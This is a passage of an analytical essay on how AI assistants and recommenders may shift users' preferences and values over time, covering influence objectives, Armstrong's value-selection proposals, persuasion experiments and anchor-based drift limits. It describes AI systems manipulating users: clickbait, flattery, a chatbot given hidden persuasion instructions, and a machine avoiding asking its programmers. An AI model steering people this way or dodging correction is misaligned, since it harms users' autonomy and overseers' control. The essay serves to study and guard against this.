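But a short horizon also hides the later harms of influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. Suppose a reader who trusts her news feed gives a sensational headline 10 points and a sober one 8 (the numbers are only illustrative). One sensational headline disillusions her, and from then on she gives sober headlines 4 points and sensational ones 1. A feed that looks one step ahead starts with the sensational headline, which scores higher, and then shows sober ones, for a ten-step total of 10 + 9 × 4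 = 46. A feed that plans all ten steps shows sober headlines until the last step and then a sensational one, for 9 × 8 + 10 = 82. A feed that replanned at every step, always looking several steps ahead, would keep showing sober headlines because it would never reach a last step.

In this case, the longer horizon protects the reader. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a system discover how to make people addicted, which it would never have found by planning only one step ahead.

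There may be no safe horizon in between. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influence is impossible at a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen on. In another, deliberately contrived example, influence is optimal at every odd horizon but at no even one. If a designer tested that system at a horizon of ten and deployed it at eleven, the optimal policy would change from not influencing the person to influencing them.

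### Three objectives meant to prevent influence

Carroll and colleagues also examine objectives that deal with influence more directly. Each of them starts from a reasonable idea.

The natural-shifts objective scores every step by the preferences the person would have had anyway:

$$U_{\text{NS}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; r_\theta(t).$$

If Alice would have had a 70% chance of still caring about her health next March without the AI's influence, then the scores from her health-conscious self get 70% of the weight for that month. The AI can't change those weights, so it can't raise its score by making her easier to please. Unlike an AI that serves her initial preferences, it also takes into account how she would have matured without it.

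The constrained objective maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that let the person's reward function change exactly as it would have naturally. The one-step objective, which Carroll and colleagues call myopic reward, has the AI maximise the score that the person, as they are now, gives the next step, and ignore everything after that.

The table shows what the AI does at first under each objective in four examples. Diana is the tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise.

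| Objective | Original Bob | Derek, who dreams of being a poet | Trusting reader | Tired Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Leaves her alone |
| One step | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |

The natural-shifts objective fails Derek because he would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing. The AI therefore keeps scoring his life by that ambition, even after he has become a poet and hates it. The objective fails the reader in a similar way. Without clickbait she would have stayed trusting, and trusting readers enjoy clickbait, so the feed keeps showing it to her even though she is now sick of it. The objective also gives the AI no reason to improve anyone beyond where they were already heading.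 If a man would have stayed depressed without help, the AI scores his recovery by the preferences he would have had while depressed.

An AI with the constrained objective does well in every column except perhaps Diana's, but mostly by doing nothing. People use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change. θ also includes beliefs, so the constraint, taken literally, would stop Alice's assistant from telling her about a bus strike she wouldn't otherwise have heard about.

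An AI that plans only one step ahead is much less useful, because it won't give a dull lesson today to help someone pass an exam next month. It can also still flatter, since a compliment can raise the rating of the reply that contains it. It won't convert the original Bob, but if Bob already believes, it will keep giving him what he wants.

Developers can also be wrong about whether a system plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders that choose one video at a time by predicting how long the viewer will keep watching over the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The system shows the video with the highest prediction, records what viewers do next, and retrains on the results. Each round makes the predictions more accurate for the system's latest behaviour, and the system then uses them to make better choices. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated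 retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. By the same logic, an assistant that picks only its next reply, but is retrained on which users still subscribe a year later, may act as if it had planned the year. Poor predictions and changing users would weaken this effect, and Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied by how much.

### The baseline for someone who uses an AI every day

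The natural-shifts and constrained objectives both depend on how the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Even for a social media feed, researchers disagree about what counts as doing nothing. Their baselines have included posts in reverse chronological order, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. The same feed can have a large influence measured against one baseline and hardly any against another. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

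"Doing nothing" is even harder to define for Alice's assistant. It could mean refusing to answer, answering as blandly as possible, or switching itself off. But even if the assistant switched itself off today, it would already have spent five years helping to shape Alice. A comparison that starts with Alice as she is now would miss all of that earlier influence.

Bob's case shows how serious this mistake could be. Suppose the AI first meets him as a believer and uses the natural-shifts objective. If its baseline is fixed at that first meeting, it shows him one more conspiracy theory and then leaves him alone, since he would have recovered by the second step. But if it recalculates the baseline from his current state at every step, he is still a believer each time, so it never stops showing him conspiracy theories.

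The other choice is to compare Alice with how she would have turned out without the assistant. She might have asked her sister for advice, or bought a rival product and changed in much the same way. The comparison requires more guesses each year, and as more people use assistants, it gets harder to find anyone similar to Alice who doesn't. A record of what Alice wanted before she started using the assistant can't show how she would have changed without it, but later conversations can't alter that record.

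### Removing the reward for steering

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different remedy, changing how the AI learns values so that it gains nothing by steering the process. His 2015 paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates the problem with an example based on a comedy sketch. A machine assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which is right, and it can predict that they will say cake. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1 point by its new values. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, so it doesn't ask. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would give up some points for the chance to ask.

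Armstrong's solution resembles a rule about evidence. If you already know that tomorrow's forecast will say rain, you should expect rain today. Let $C(u)$ mean that $u$ is the correct set of values. Armstrong requires that no action $a$ change the probability the machine expects to assign to any $u$:

$$E\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The machine can still learn, because an answer may move its estimate from 50% to 0% or 100%, but it can't expect to move the estimate in a direction it chooses. The condition also has to hold given any further fact. Otherwise, the machine could gain by avoiding information such as "the right option is the harder one".

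Suppose Alice's assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that she wants reminders about food, and can predict that she will say no if it asks at eleven at night. The assistant gains nothing by choosing that hour, because hearing an answer it already predicted shouldn't change its estimate. If her late-night answer is good evidence of what she wants, the assistant should have lowered its estimate when it made the prediction, and if it isn't, the estimate should stay at 50%.

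Armstrong didn't know how to build such a machine, and offered a cruder design that compensates the AI for every change of values. When it switches from values $u$ to values $v$, its new score is

$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u),$$

plus a constant left over from earlier switches. The second term takes away what it expects to score under the new values, and the third gives it what it would have expected had the switch failed. If the assistant expects 50 points from serving the old Alice and 80 from serving the new one, its expected total after the switch is 80 − 80 + 50 = 50. It therefore has no reason to soothe her into being easier to please, and no reason to stop her from changing either.

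Because of this indifference, the AI has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it might build helper programs that lack one. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. For example, if an assistant like this expected Alice's preferences to change before next year, it would ruin next year's plans for her to make tonight slightly better.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties for an AI that learns its goals while acting on them. The learning process is *unriggable* if the AI can't steer it towards goals that are easier to achieve. It is *uninfluenceable* if it works by learning facts about the environment. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

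That works well when there is a fact to find, such as which box holds Fred's diamond. It is less clear what the fact would be for Alice, who forms some of her values in her conversations with the assistant. The process could aim at what she wanted last spring, which risks lock-in, or at what she would have come to want without the assistant, which brings back the baseline problem.

Armstrong also concedes that removing the AI's power to steer is only part of the answer. According to *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, it turns a steered process into a random walk, which greatly slows the drift. Suppose Alice talks to her assistant once a day for about 27 years, or 10,000 conversations, and each one moves her values by one small step. If every step went in the same direction, she would end up 10,000 steps from where she began, while steps in random directions would typically take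 her about 100 steps away. But the random walk still has no limit, and nothing makes it more likely to lead to values she would like.

Some people would instead restrict the AI's methods, for example to relaxed conversation. Armstrong doubts this would be enough. People can't easily change each other's core values by talking, but a very capable AI might be able to.

### Experiments on beliefs and opinions

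Research on how much conversations with AI change people has mostly measured factual beliefs and political opinions. One of the best-known results is beneficial. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) puts the average reduction across nine trials of such dialogues at 0.45 standard deviations.

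This is influence by Carroll and colleagues' definition, and the constrained objective would forbid it. But the AI corrected false beliefs with evidence people could check. Someone who stops believing the moon landing was staged can care about honesty and distrust governments as much as before. If Bob's AI had corrected his beliefs this way, few people would want a stopping rule to apply.

Changes in political opinion seem to fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to change their view on an issue. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a larger loss. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 at follow-up, while the effect of expert human persuaders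 fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

In these experiments, people had a conversation meant to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested something closer to Alice's situation. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot built for the study. After four weeks, some participants got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks with this version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36, measured immediately afterwards. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the two effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

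The hidden arguments came up rarely, with the chatbot raising basic income in about 3.4% of conversations and never raising it with 40% of the people in that group. Rarity only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068. A passing remark probably has much less effect than a whole conversation on the subject. People in the group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

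This is good evidence against the fear that a hidden instruction can quietly convert millions of voters, but weaker evidence about Alice. People seldom discuss politics with chatbots, and only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, whereas dinner comes up every day. The researchers also chose one topic and gave the chatbot a restrained instruction, but an assistant trained on satisfaction could shift Alice on any subject where doing so raised its score.

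Velez and colleagues suggest a check that avoids the baseline problem. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can send it the same prompts over time and see whether its replies start to favor one side. Testing an assistant like Alice's this way is much easier than working out who she would have been without it.

An AI can change how a person acts even if her stated opinions stay much the same, so a check on those opinions could miss the change. In one study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. People's attitudes changed more when they felt they had learned something, but their behaviour didn't.

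### Experiments on values

Fewer experiments have looked at values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to change some of the ratings, arguing for leniency on acts a person had rated above five and for strictness on acts rated below five. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average and were at 6.8 about two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. The low ratings, from only 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings barely moved for acts that people hadn't discussed in moral terms.

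Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those taken just after the conversations. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something twice, so this drift could account for some of the change. The acts used for comparison stayed stable, but they started near the middle, so their stability is only partial evidence against this explanation. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled it out.

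It isn't clear that anyone's values changed. Someone could judge the manager less harshly because the chatbot pointed out that the relative might improve, and still care about fairness as much as before. The conversations also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly, with a standard questionnaire on what matters to a person. It asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed not to recommend anything, and their instructions named no values. The other participants read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Those who had a conversation then put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones, especially on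 values to do with personal success. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It had almost vanished by the next task, which participants did without AI.

A shift that fades within one task isn't value drift, and an assistant would be wrong to update on it. But all three models moved people in nearly the same direction, though nobody had asked them to persuade anyone. In Armstrong's random walk, an AI with no reason to steer pushes people in directions that tend to cancel out. If the pushes share a direction and even a small part of each one lasts, they will add up much as deliberate steering would. Nobody has yet shown that any part lasts. Testing this would take months of daily use, with a values questionnaire on days when people hadn't talked to the AI.

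### Experiments on reliance

An AI can also change how much people want to use it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group and about 10% in the free-choice group. Participants also said whether they would turn to an AI, and whether they would turn to a person, in a range of situations. The researchers concluded that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose to receive it.

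Four weeks is a short time for someone to change where they go for comfort, and this kind of change makes other changes harder to detect. If Alice starts taking her troubles to her assistant instead of her sister, the assistant has more opportunity to influence her, and her sister is less likely to notice if it does.

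## Why approval of each step is not enough, and how to limit the total distance

Suppose a designer removed the assistant's influence completely, so that every change in Alice's preferences came from her own life, and suppose she approved of each change when it happened. Even then, it might not be safe for the assistant to follow all of them, because after thirty years she could have values that she would have rejected at the start. By the time she approved the last change, the earlier ones would already have affected what she approved of.

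Some changes don't involve a decision that she could approve or reject. One San Francisco Bay Area resident worried that they cared less about extreme inequality after seeing it so often that it no longer frustrated them as much. No argument had changed this person's mind, and an assistant would have had no particular day on which to object.

### Rules that ignore the starting point

An AI might extrapolate people's values until they no longer want to change, and then act on the result. *Values determined by "stopping" properties* (Armstrong, 2018) argues against rules of this kind and describes two futures that would satisfy this one. In the first, people pursue pleasure until they become lotus-eaters, too drowsily content to want to wake up. In the second, competition leads uploads (people running as software) to give up more and more of their minds for efficiency, until nobody is left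 who could want anything different.

The rule "stop when the person no longer wants to change" is local, because it depends only on the person's state when the process stops. A population of monks and a population of gamblers could both end up as lotus-eaters, and the rule would accept both results. So the end state depends mostly on which states are stable, and much less on what people valued at the start. Armstrong thinks coherent extrapolated volition has this problem, since it is meant to run until the idealised person sees no further need to change. A system that defines people's values as whatever they answer to a question has the same problem, no matter how the AI got the answer.

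Asking Alice to approve each change is also a local rule, because it depends only on what she approves just before that change, not on what she would have approved earlier.

One commenter replied that stability isn't what makes the lotus-eaters' future bad, since a future that kept swinging between the lotus-eaters and the uploads would be about as bad as either. That seems right, but the local rule would still accept the lotus-eaters, because it doesn't take into account what people wanted at the start.

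### A million small gains

Armstrong uses a game to show how far a local process can go. Two players each start with the number 1,000,000 and take turns lowering their own number for as long as they want. With the payoffs as Armstrong words them, the second undercut gains nothing. But the downward slide he describes does happen with payoffs like those of the traveller's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory in which both players receive the lower number in euros and whoever named it gets two euros more.

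| | A's number | B's number | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A undercuts | 999,999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 999,999 |
| B undercuts | 999,999 | 999,998 | 999,998 | 1,000,000 |
| A undercuts | 999,997 | 999,998 | 999,999 | 999,997 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each move earns the player who makes it one euro more than not moving, so a player who thinks only one move ahead always moves. After the first move, each move also costs the other player three euros. A million moves later, neither player can gain by moving, and they share 2 euros instead of 2 million.

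If they had started at ten million, they would have finished at the same two numbers and lost ten times as much. A rule tied to the starting point would have stopped them early. For example, if neither player had been allowed to go below 900,000, they would have finished with 1,800,002 euros between them. Nobody has to work out which undercut was the mistake to apply such a rule.

### Mahatma Armstrong

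In the game, two players harm each other. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, describes a slide that involves only one person, in which each version of himself chooses the values of the next:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans, and cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, and decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
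4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that anything can be beautiful to the right observer, so he makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

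Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen. He also denies that Armstrong 7's values deserve any credit for having developed from his own. Torture could probably make him accept any values, and those would have developed from his own too. An opponent might answer that this case is different because Armstrong wanted to take this path. Armstrong replies that he wants a different path now that he knows where this one leads.

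Some readers thought the story depended on bad reasoning that a more intelligent person would avoid. For example, "value everything worthwhile" is circular, and an unclear boundary around sentience doesn't make a bacterium as sentient as a dog. These criticisms of the example are fair, but they don't show that a series of better arguments would lead to values Armstrong 1 could accept.

In a comment, Yudkowsky imagined showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation, the human asks to be made a little smarter so that he can answer, and the AI asks for a rule for telling which ways of making him smarter are safe.

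Readers disagreed about which step was the bad one. One chose the very first, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anyone's values. Others objected to the third, the fourth or the fifth, and one would accept every step up to Armstrong 6. A designer writing a test for each step would have to settle this disagreement first. A limit on the total distance from Armstrong 1 lets the designer reject Armstrong 7 without settling it.

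### Gandhi's pills

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* explains why the person on the slope is badly placed to set such a limit. Gandhi would refuse any pill that turned him into a murderer, but someone offers him a million dollars to take one that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. With 99% of his pacifism, he still wouldn't kill anyone, and he could give the money to a charity that saves lives. He takes the pill and then gets the same offer again.

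Suppose the original Gandhi decides to stop after five pills, because he can't be sure of keeping to his ideals below 95%. By the time he is offered a sixth, he has only 95% of his original pacifism. He minds violence slightly less, so falling to 90% seems about as harmless to him as falling to 95% seemed to the original. If each successive Gandhi accepts a further drop of five points, but no more, then twenty such decisions take him through 100 pills and leave him with 100 million dollars and no reluctance to murder.

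Refusing even the first pill would be safe, but Gandhi would give up a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly matters. Alexander suggests a Schelling fence, an arbitrary line that a person commits in advance to defend. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth.

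The Gandhi at 95% will want to move this fence to 90%, for the same reason that the original Gandhi built it at 95%. So the fence works only if he can't move it, or if moving it costs him too much. The threat of losing possessions worth three million dollars might not stop him if he expects to earn five million from his next five pills.

Alexander's account also suggests where fences are needed. A slope is slippery when each step makes a person less willing to resist the next one. Learning to love jazz probably didn't make Daniel any more willing to give up his other values. But someone who gets used to telling small lies at work may mind larger ones less, so an assistant has more reason to watch for changes in a person's honesty than in their taste in music.

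Limits are easier to keep when they stand out from the alternatives. Alexander describes planning to stop playing a computer game at midnight and then wanting ten more minutes, first at midnight and again at 12:10. Midnight is a better place to stop than 12:10, which is no more special than 12:20. For the same reason, Alice would probably find "no fast food on weekdays" easier to keep to than "fast food for at most 23% of dinners".

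*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019) compares fences with judging each case on its merits. It recommends fences for values that are hard to measure, take years to show results or involve commitments to other people. For example, a parent may find on any given evening that finishing work matters more than one family dinner, but missing many dinners could mean that the family no longer eats together when the children are teenagers. It advises more caution about fences when circumstances change quickly, or when one person makes rules for another. A developer who sets a limit for Alice without asking her is making a rule for another person.

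A critic of the essay objected that a fence protects a person's behavior but not the values behind it, so if her values change anyway, she is left following rules she no longer believes in. A defender replied that people strengthen their values by acting on them. Both seem plausible. A man who keeps going to church out of duty might keep his faith, or he might come to resent it. An assistant couldn't tell which had happened from his attendance alone, so it would still need some measure of his values.

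### Measuring the distance from an anchor

Armstrong's main remedy is to penalise the process for moving too far from its starting point. He admits that nobody can define a person's initial values exactly, but thinks we can still say that some values are further from them than others. An AI whose only goal is paperclips is very far from any human starting point, and one whose only goal is money is quite far. A world where recognisable humans do recognisably human things is much closer.

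A designer could turn this penalty into a limit for Alice's assistant. The assistant would keep a dated record of her values as the anchor and follow her changes without further checks as long as her values stayed within a set distance of that record.

For the distance itself, Armstrong suggested asking how much the old values would lose if the new ones made the decisions. Let $U$ and $V$ be two sets of values, each of which gives every option a score. Let $E_V(U)$ be the expected score by $U$'s standard when someone who maximises $V$ chooses. The distance from $U$ to $V$ is then

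$$d(U,V) = E_U(U) - E_V(U).$$

Take the lawyer who starts out defending tenants and ends up lobbying for landlords. Suppose she has three possible jobs, and scores them like this at three points in her career:

| | Tenants only | Mixed practice | Lobbying for landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start ($U$) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| In mid-career ($V$) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Fifteen years on ($W$) | 0 | 8 | 10 |

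At the start of her career, she would choose to work only for tenants, which she scores at 10. In mid-career she would choose the mixed practice, which her young self scores at 9, so $d(U,V)=10-9=1$. Her oldest self would choose lobbying, which her mid-career self scores at 8, so $d(V,W)=10-8=2$. But her young self scores lobbying at 0, so $d(U,W)=10-0=10$.

Under Armstrong's measure, the total distance can be larger than the sum of the steps. On a map, by contrast, walking one kilometre and then two can't take you ten kilometres from home. An assistant that allowed up to 2 points of loss at each step would accept both of the lawyer's changes. One that allowed up to 5 points of loss from the anchor would accept the mixed practice but not the lobbying.

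The measure also depends on direction. If the mid-career lawyer went back to her original values, she would work only for tenants, which she now scores at 4. So $d(V,U)=10-4=6$, whereas moving on to the lobbyist's values would lose her only 2 points. If her assistant asked whether she wanted her old values back, she would have a stronger reason to refuse than to resist the next change.

The measure assumes that people have such scores, which Armstrong calls false. It also depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying all the young lawyer's scores by ten would make every distance from her ten times as large. A designer could fix this by dividing each loss by the gap between her scores for the best and worst options, which gives 10% for the mid-career values and 100% for the final ones.

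The distance also depends on which options are available. If nobody offered the lawyer a lobbying job, her oldest self would choose the mixed practice, and $d(U,W)$ would fall from 10 to 1 with no change in her values. Another commenter similarly pointed out that people might choose a future devoted to pleasure because they no longer care about anything else, or because pleasure has become extremely easy to produce. An assistant could reduce this problem by using the same list of hypothetical choices every year.

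### Values that matter less

The AI safety writer Kaj Sotala objected that values can move arbitrarily far without becoming arbitrarily bad. Suppose a person has a hundred values and only ten are important to her. If those ten stay the same, the other ninety could change completely without much harm. Sotala valued things like nature, literature and democracy, but would accept descendants who had replaced them all with something incomprehensible, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much.

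Armstrong wondered in what sense these were Sotala's values. Sotala explained that some were things to enjoy in one's own life, and that other people need not care about them. So losing a love of literature might be a large change if it happened to Sotala, but no loss if it happened to a great-grandchild.

A measure that only counts differences would miss this. The Jaccard distance, which Sotala mentioned as probably a bad choice, takes all the values that at least one of two people holds and gives the fraction that they don't share. If Alice keeps her three original values and acquires seven hobbies that she also counts as values, her distance from her earlier self is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, although she has lost nothing.

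Armstrong's measure does better, because the old scores determine how much each change matters. If the young lawyer never cared where her office was, a new preference about its location doesn't count. But the assistant has to know what she cared about and how much, and a record of her ordinary choices may not include values that those choices never tested.

Comparing what people say over time would be cheaper. *SPASM* (2026), a framework for generating long dialogues between simulated personas, puts the same three questions to a persona as the conversation goes on. One asks what motivates it at this stage of its life. A program turns each answer $r_t$ into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compares it with the embedding of the first answer $r_0$:

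$$\text{Drift}_t = 1 - \frac{\text{emb}(r_t)\cdot\text{emb}(r_0)}{\lVert\text{emb}(r_t)\rVert\,\lVert\text{emb}(r_0)\rVert}.$$

The result is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. An assistant could ask Alice the same questions every year and compare each year's answers with her first ones. But answers with similar wording can express different values. A doctor whose answer changes from "my patients" to "my students" might get about the same score as if it had changed to "my investors".

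### Why the anchor shouldn't follow the person

Most personalised assistants already keep a model of their user, but this model is a poor anchor because the assistant keeps updating it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* contains equations that show the effect of these updates.

The equations represent a user's values as a point $V$, and the assistant's model of them as another point $M$. A third point $E$ stands for the values best suited to the user's social environment. At each step, the user moves a little towards $E$ by learning from experience, and a little towards $M$ because the assistant influences her. The assistant's model moves towards the user:

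$$\dot V = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $w$ is how fast the user learns from her environment, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant learns about her. The dots mean rates of change.

Suppose the environment moves steadily in one direction at speed $v$. After a while, the user and the model move at that speed too. For the model to move at speed $v$, $\lambda(V-M)$ must equal $v$, so the gap between the user and the model is

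$$V-M = \frac{v}{\lambda}.$$

With the default settings $v=0.002$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the gap stays at 0.02 however far the user drifts. After 1,000 steps she would be about 1.9 units from where she started, which is more than the 1.5 units that the researchers call an extreme shock in one of their simulations. If the assistant started with an accurate model of her, an alarm set to go off at a gap of 0.03 would never do so. With an anchor fixed at her starting point, an alarm set at 0.5 would go off after about 290 steps.

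The assistant also slows her down. Its model is always slightly out of date, so its influence pulls her back towards her recent past. The equations put her lag behind the environment at

$$E-V = \frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

With the default $w=0.05$, the lag is 0.04 with no pull from the assistant and 0.08 with the default pull of $\alpha=0.1$. The table shows how both lags depend on how fast the assistant learns.

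| Assistant's learning rate $\lambda$ | Gap between user and model | User's lag behind her environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.048 |

An assistant that quickly updates its model of a user's preferences hardly holds her back, but the model stays too close to her current preferences for the gap to serve as a warning. Slower updates widen the gap, but they also leave the assistant acting on outdated preferences for longer. A designer can avoid this trade-off by keeping an up-to-date model for everyday help and a fixed one that the assistant uses only to measure how far the user has moved.

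The assistant should use the fixed record only for measuring. If it froze its model on the first day and kept pulling her towards it with the default strength, then under the same equations she would move at only a third of the environment's speed. She would fall further behind for as long as the environment kept moving, which is the kind of lock-in that results from never following a person's changes.

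### What the model assumes

The numbers show how the two anchors differ, but they aren't estimates for real people, because the researchers chose the settings and assumed the strength of the assistant's pull. The equations treat values as points in a continuous space and make every influence proportional to distance, so they leave out people who react against an opinion by moving away from it. The environment wanders at random in the simulations, and the steady drift in one direction is a simplification that makes the equations easier to solve.

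The most serious limitation for a stopping rule is that the model assumes the user should be at $E$, so a user who lags behind her environment is always worse off. That may be reasonable when a society is adapting to a new technology, but if the society were gradually abandoning protections for human rights, the lag could be good. The researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive from harmful drift.

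Adaptive alignment, their proposed remedy for lag, has the same limitation. The assistant reduces its pull when the user is far from $E$, and can also learn about her faster. In their simulation, this lets her catch up after a sudden change. But the assistant would need to estimate $E$. If it took Bob's new circle of conspiracy theorists as his environment, it would reduce its pull toward his old values just when they might have protected him.

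A user's satisfaction also seems to be a poor warning of drift. In the model, people use an assistant less as the gap between their values and its estimate of them grows. At the default settings, a gap of 0.02 still leaves the probability of use at about 99.8%, however far the user and the assistant have drifted together. The researchers call this a trust trap, and add that flattery makes it worse by hiding the gap. Alice could be entirely happy with an assistant that had followed her to values she once feared.

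### When the anchor is a bigot or a child

A fixed anchor can hold someone to values that she was right to leave behind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, asks how the ancient Greeks could have programmed a powerful AI without binding later generations to ancient Greek values. Anyone who told an AI today to preserve "liberal democratic values" would face the same problem. They would probably want to adjust their definition after a few more conversations, and they wouldn't want their first attempt still in force a million years later.

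Distance alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong, either. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *future proof ethics* argues that we see moral progress in history because morals have moved closer to our own. People in the past would have seen the same movement as decline, and we should expect to see future changes as decline too.

In a comment on Mahatma Armstrong, Lukas Gloor imagined an eighteenth-century man who rejects a good argument for the rights of black people because it would also imply rights for women. Gloor concluded that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the final result until he has gone through all the arguments. Another commenter compared people who worry about drift to children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and set out to solve "the problem of growing up".

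These objections seem decisive against a limit that forces a person back to her anchor, but they are weaker against one that makes the assistant stop and check before it continues to follow her. The eighteenth-century man could cross such a limit on his way to better values, though he would face a delay and some questions. The anchor can also record how he wanted to change. If he said he was willing to be persuaded by good arguments, and such arguments later changed his mind, his new views are closer to his original wishes than a comparison of his old and new opinions would suggest.

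Even a mild limit could do harm by slowing social change if everyone had one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* extends its model to a society whose norms partly follow its members' values. When assistants pull their users back, the norms change more slowly, which gives people less to adapt to. If norms follow people at the same rate as people learn from their environment, the default pull cuts the pace of social change from a half to a third of what outside pressures alone would produce. A stopping rule that only has the assistant ask questions should have less effect, but it would still somewhat slow every reformer as well as every extremist.

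### If the right values are far away

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the truth might be far from everyone's present values, and a limit on distance could stop people from reaching it. Some moral realists expect the truth to horrify us at first.

Armstrong replies that we should be able to tell now that a good destination is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. Someone who is confident about the destination can either show that it is good or let him add some tie to present values. He thinks the tie should make little difference if the destination is as good as the realist expects. This reply works against a realist who expects to end up somewhere we would mostly like, but not against one who expects to be horrified, because the tie might then exclude the truth. Armstrong would rather take that risk than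 head for an unknown destination that he expects to find awful.

Armstrong argued that if a process leads from many starting points to only a few end states, the process influences the result more than the initial values do. The same convergence could perhaps be a sign that the process has found the truth, and another commenter suggested that it might mean objective morality exists. Armstrong replied with an example in which ten trillion starting points lead to a thousand end states, which he thought would rule out moral realism and show that the process was flawed. A critic questioned whether it would show a flaw, since a good search should often lead from many starting points to a few good answers.

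The critic is right that convergence doesn't prove a process faulty, but it doesn't show that the process has found the truth either. The undercutting game ends at 1 and 0 from every starting number above them, and this reveals nothing about morality. Someone has to examine why a process converges to tell whether people have discovered something or just drifted.

### Limiting the steps or letting the two selves argue

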